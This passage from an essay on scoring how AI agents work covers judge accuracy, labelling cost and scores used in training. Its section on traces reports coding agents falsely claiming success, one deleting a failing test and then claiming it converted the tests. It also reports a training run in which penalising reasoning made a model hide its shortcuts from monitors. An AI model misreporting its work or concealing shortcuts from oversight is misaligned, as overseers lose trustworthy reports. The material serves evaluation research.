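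A judge's agreement with experts doesn't answer this objection. In *ClawTrack* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8's scores for how agents worked correlated at 0.912 with experts' scores on a sample of 50 turns. The judge could probably stand in for the experts, but both could be measuring something that the outcome and the cost already show.

### What a process score adds

Psychologists use the term incremental validity for the improvement in prediction that a new test brings when they add it to existing ones. For a process score, meaning any score for how an agent worked, it is

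incremental validity = accuracy of predictions from outcome, cost and process score − accuracy of predictions from outcome and cost

The predictions concern a result that the evaluator cares about but can't see yet. For the bus report, that might be whether it passes an audit by the transport office's accountants. Suppose reports with poor sources usually fail the audit. A score for finding sources would then predict the result well. But if the agent also gives up early whenever it finds poor sources, a short run already predicts failure, and the score adds nothing.

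*Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured incremental validity in software. Agents had to write a test for an unfixed bug in a Python project. They could run the test on the buggy code but couldn't see the fix. The visible outcome was whether the test ran and whether it failed, as it should while the bug remains. The stricter hidden result required the test to pass once the researchers applied the real fix, give the same result when they repeated the check, and still fail after an unrelated change to the project.

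Three small models completed 1,255 runs on 158 tasks. In 722 runs, the test failed on the buggy code, which looked like success, but only 208 of those tests met the hidden standard. Most of the other 514 failed for reasons the fix didn't address.

Five judge set-ups then read the runs without seeing the outcome or the hidden result. Each judge rated grounding, reproduction, attribution, specificity and recovery from 1 to 5, and the average was the process score. The researchers measured predictions by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that a prediction ranks a randomly chosen run that met the hidden standard above a randomly chosen one that didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Predictions from the outcome and cost together reached an AUC of 0.826.

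| Judge | AUC of the process score alone | Added to outcome and cost (95% interval) | Added when the baseline also has counts of actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.642 | 0.014 (−0.011 to 0.050) | 0.010 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.676 | 0.020 (−0.014 to 0.060) | 0.006 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.665 | 0.023 (−0.006 to 0.065) | 0.008 |
| Qwen3-14B with reasoning | 0.700 | 0.018 (−0.012 to 0.057) | 0.010 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.728 | 0.050 (0.013 to 0.095) | 0.020 |

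Four of the five judges did not detectably improve the prediction, though they may have improved it a little. The largest judge raised AUC to 0.876, which means the prediction would put about five more of every 100 such pairs of runs in the right order. Reasoning before scoring made the 14B judge better at reading runs but didn't increase how much it improved the prediction.

The counts in the last column are eight simple facts from the log, such as how many files the agent read and whether it ever ran its own test. These counts may not replace the judge, although Yan and colleagues conclude that counting recovers most of what the largest judge contributes. If it did, adding the counts should have raised the baseline much further than from 0.826 to 0.827. Predictions that used the judge's score reached 0.876 without the counts but only 0.847 with them. The extra variables may have made the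 predictions transfer less well, since the researchers always tested them on a project left out of the fitting. Logging the counts is still sensible because it takes almost no effort.

It is also unclear how much of the 0.050 comes from the process. The judge could read the submitted test, and four of the five qualities are closely related to what the hidden result requires of the test. The fifth, recovery, added nothing by itself, while specificity added 0.060. Yan and colleagues also tried three published metrics. The two that consider what the test does added 0.053 (MCP-Bench) and 0.034 (Agent-as-a-Judge). TRACE, which combines several process qualities, lowered AUC by 0.006. The judge may therefore have helped most by reading the finished work carefully. Even so, the average of its five ratings added 0.050, compared with 0.030 for the single overall mark it gave in the same call.

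### What the judge knows, and where it helps

Telling the largest judge the result of the visible check raised the AUC of its score alone from 0.728 to 0.831, but the gain came from information the evaluator already had. An evaluator who wants a process score to add information beyond the outcome should therefore hide the outcome from the judge. Showing the judge the real fix made no clear difference, and neither did hiding the results of the agent's tool calls.

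Even when a scorer is given a run's outcome, its step scores don't always just repeat that outcome. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) describes a small trained model that is given the outcome and then scores each step. In ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, the kind of step explained 39% of the variation in the model's scores, and the outcome explained 7%.

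In Yan and colleagues' study, the process score helped most when the visible outcome was least informative. Among the 722 runs whose tests failed on the buggy code, 42.0% of those with above-median process scores met the hidden standard, compared with 17.2% of the rest. The score added 0.110 on runs by the smallest agent model, whose visible outcomes were a poor guide, but only 0.012 on runs by the largest. An evaluator who rejected half of all runs would keep about 202 of the 208 good tests (97.1%) with the score and 194 (93.3%) without it. The score barely helped in picking the best of several attempts.

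All the judges were small open models, far less capable than current frontier models. Gemma-3-27B, a judge of similar size from another family, added 0.049, but the study can't show what a much larger judge would add. Two projects supplied 91% of the tests that met the hidden standard, so the figures may not hold for other software, let alone for research reports.

The study also measured only prediction, and a stage score that doesn't improve prediction can still help with diagnosis. Suppose the transport office's check catches every bad bus report. No stage score can then improve the prediction, so each has an incremental validity of zero. The developer still needs to know whether the agent missed the main sources or misread the cost tables. AgentEval's results are more relevant to that question, since scoring each step with its inputs found more than twice as many failing steps as checking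 the final output.

### What stage scores cost

People are by far the most expensive source of stage scores. In *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divided 305 computer tasks into 2,814 subgoals. Annotators marked which subgoal each step of an agent's run aimed at, whether that subgoal was feasible, and whether the step advanced or completed it. This took more than 5,000 hours, or over 16 hours per task. GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting did the same labelling for an estimated $249.60, about 82 cents per task.

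GPT-5.6 Sol was nearly as reliable as people on some labels but not on others. Wang and colleagues used macro-F1, an accuracy measure out of 100 that weights rare and common labels equally. The model scored 94.3 on whether a step completed a subgoal, compared with 97.6 for people. It scored 74.7 on whether a step made progress (people scored 94.1) and 61.9 on whether a subgoal was feasible (people scored 91.6). An evaluator on a limited budget should therefore score whether the agent finished each stage before paying for a verdict on every step.

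The number of tokens used also depends on how much the judge reads and how often. *MCAIR* (2026) reports that a GPT-4o mini judge used an average of 4,960 tokens when it read the full run, compared with 1,160 when it read only the final answer. The judge in *MyPCBench* (2026) rereads the whole run for every criterion, an average of 6.5 times per task. At these rates, reading the full run once per criterion would use about 28 times as many tokens as a single call on the final answer.

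The cost of grading a large archive adds up even if a model reads each run only once. *Quality, Not Just Outcome* (2026) estimates that having GPT-4o grade 38,382 coding runs once each would cost about $2,750, or 7 cents per run. Small trained scorers are much cheaper to run, but someone has to train them first. In *Credit Assignment*, Claude Sonnet 5 cost tens to hundreds of times as much as the paper's own scorer.

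Most evaluators don't need to score every run. At OSWorld-Pro's price, grading the stages of 100 failed runs would cost about $82. Staff time to set up the stages and checks will often cost more. With AgentEval, setup took 20 to 30 hours for each new kind of task.

### Valid but unusual routes

A stage score can also penalise an agent for doing the task well in an unexpected way. Suppose the bus agent finds a government dataset with comparable costs for every city. If the rubric gives credit for opening each operator's accounts, the agent would lose marks for a good decision. Sahoo and colleagues' program made this kind of mistake when it labelled some valid solutions lucky because they differed from its map. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* advises developers against enforcing a rigid sequence of tool calls on complex tasks, and suggests asking a judge whether the agent's steps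 solved the problem safely.

Another remedy is to give each run two scores and keep the higher one, as *Search-P1* (2026) does when training search agents. One score measures how well the agent carried out its own plan, and the other how much of a reference plan it covered:

own-plan score = plan quality × (planned steps carried out ÷ steps planned) × (planned steps carried out ÷ all actions)

reference score = (reference steps covered ÷ reference steps) × (reference steps covered ÷ all actions)

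Suppose the bus agent writes a four-step plan rated 0.9 for quality, carries out all four steps in five actions, and covers two of the reference plan's five steps. It scores 0.9 × 4/4 × 4/5 = 0.72 against its own plan and 2/5 × 2/5 = 0.16 against the reference plan. The method uses the higher score, 0.72, rather than the average, 0.44. It relies heavily on the plan-quality rating, because without it an agent could earn a high score by following a bad plan exactly.

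Evaluators can score efficiency without choosing a preferred route if they can work out the fewest actions that a permitted solution needs. *DetourBench* (2026) does this for 25 tasks. Five models solved eight of the tasks on every attempt, so success rates couldn't separate the models on those tasks, but the number of actions they took still did. Nobody can calculate such a minimum for a research report. *EmbodiedWorld-200K* (2026), which covers agents that move through physical spaces, uses a more widely applicable method. It reports how close the agent came to its goal separately from how closely it followed the reference path, so readers can recognise a successful detour.

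### Traces, and scores used for training

Every process score depends on the trace, and the agent's own account of its work is the least reliable part. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, found that coding agents seriously misrepresented their success in around 2% of 8,600 real sessions. In one session, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported that it had converted the tests. It had mentioned the deletion in its reasoning, so a judge that read the reasoning as well as the closing message could have caught the false claim.

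That safeguard weakens if training teaches a model to leave such things out. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

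If those signs track the number of shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number that went unmentioned rose from about 11 to 46. An evaluator who counted mentions would have reported a large improvement while the behaviour got worse. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

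Process measures can still be useful in training. OpenAI reported in *CoT Monitoring* that rewarding models partly on a monitor's reading of their reasoning produced more capable and better aligned agents when the optimisation was light. Rewarding what a stage produced, such as a cost table whose figures appear on the cited pages, should also be safer than rewarding what the agent wrote about its work. But agents can learn to exploit any measure used as a reward, so developers need a second measure that they never train on, such as the hidden result in Yan and colleagues' study.

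### Choosing the cheapest adequate score

| Purpose | Cheapest adequate score | When to add stage scores |
|---|---|---|
| Rank systems | An answer check if one covers the task, otherwise blind comparisons in pairs with a control for length | When nearly all the systems pass or nearly all fail |
| Accept or reject an output | An answer check, then an overall judgement of the outputs that pass | When bad outputs often get through, and a trial shows that the stage scores help to predict which ones |
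| Diagnose a weakness | Program checks on what each stage produced in a sample of failed runs, with a judge for the questions a program can't answer | From the start, because a total rarely identifies the weak stage |
| Train a system | The outcome of the whole run, which theory suggests can be enough under certain conditions | When successes are too rare to learn from, with a separate measure kept out of training and no penalty on written reasoning |
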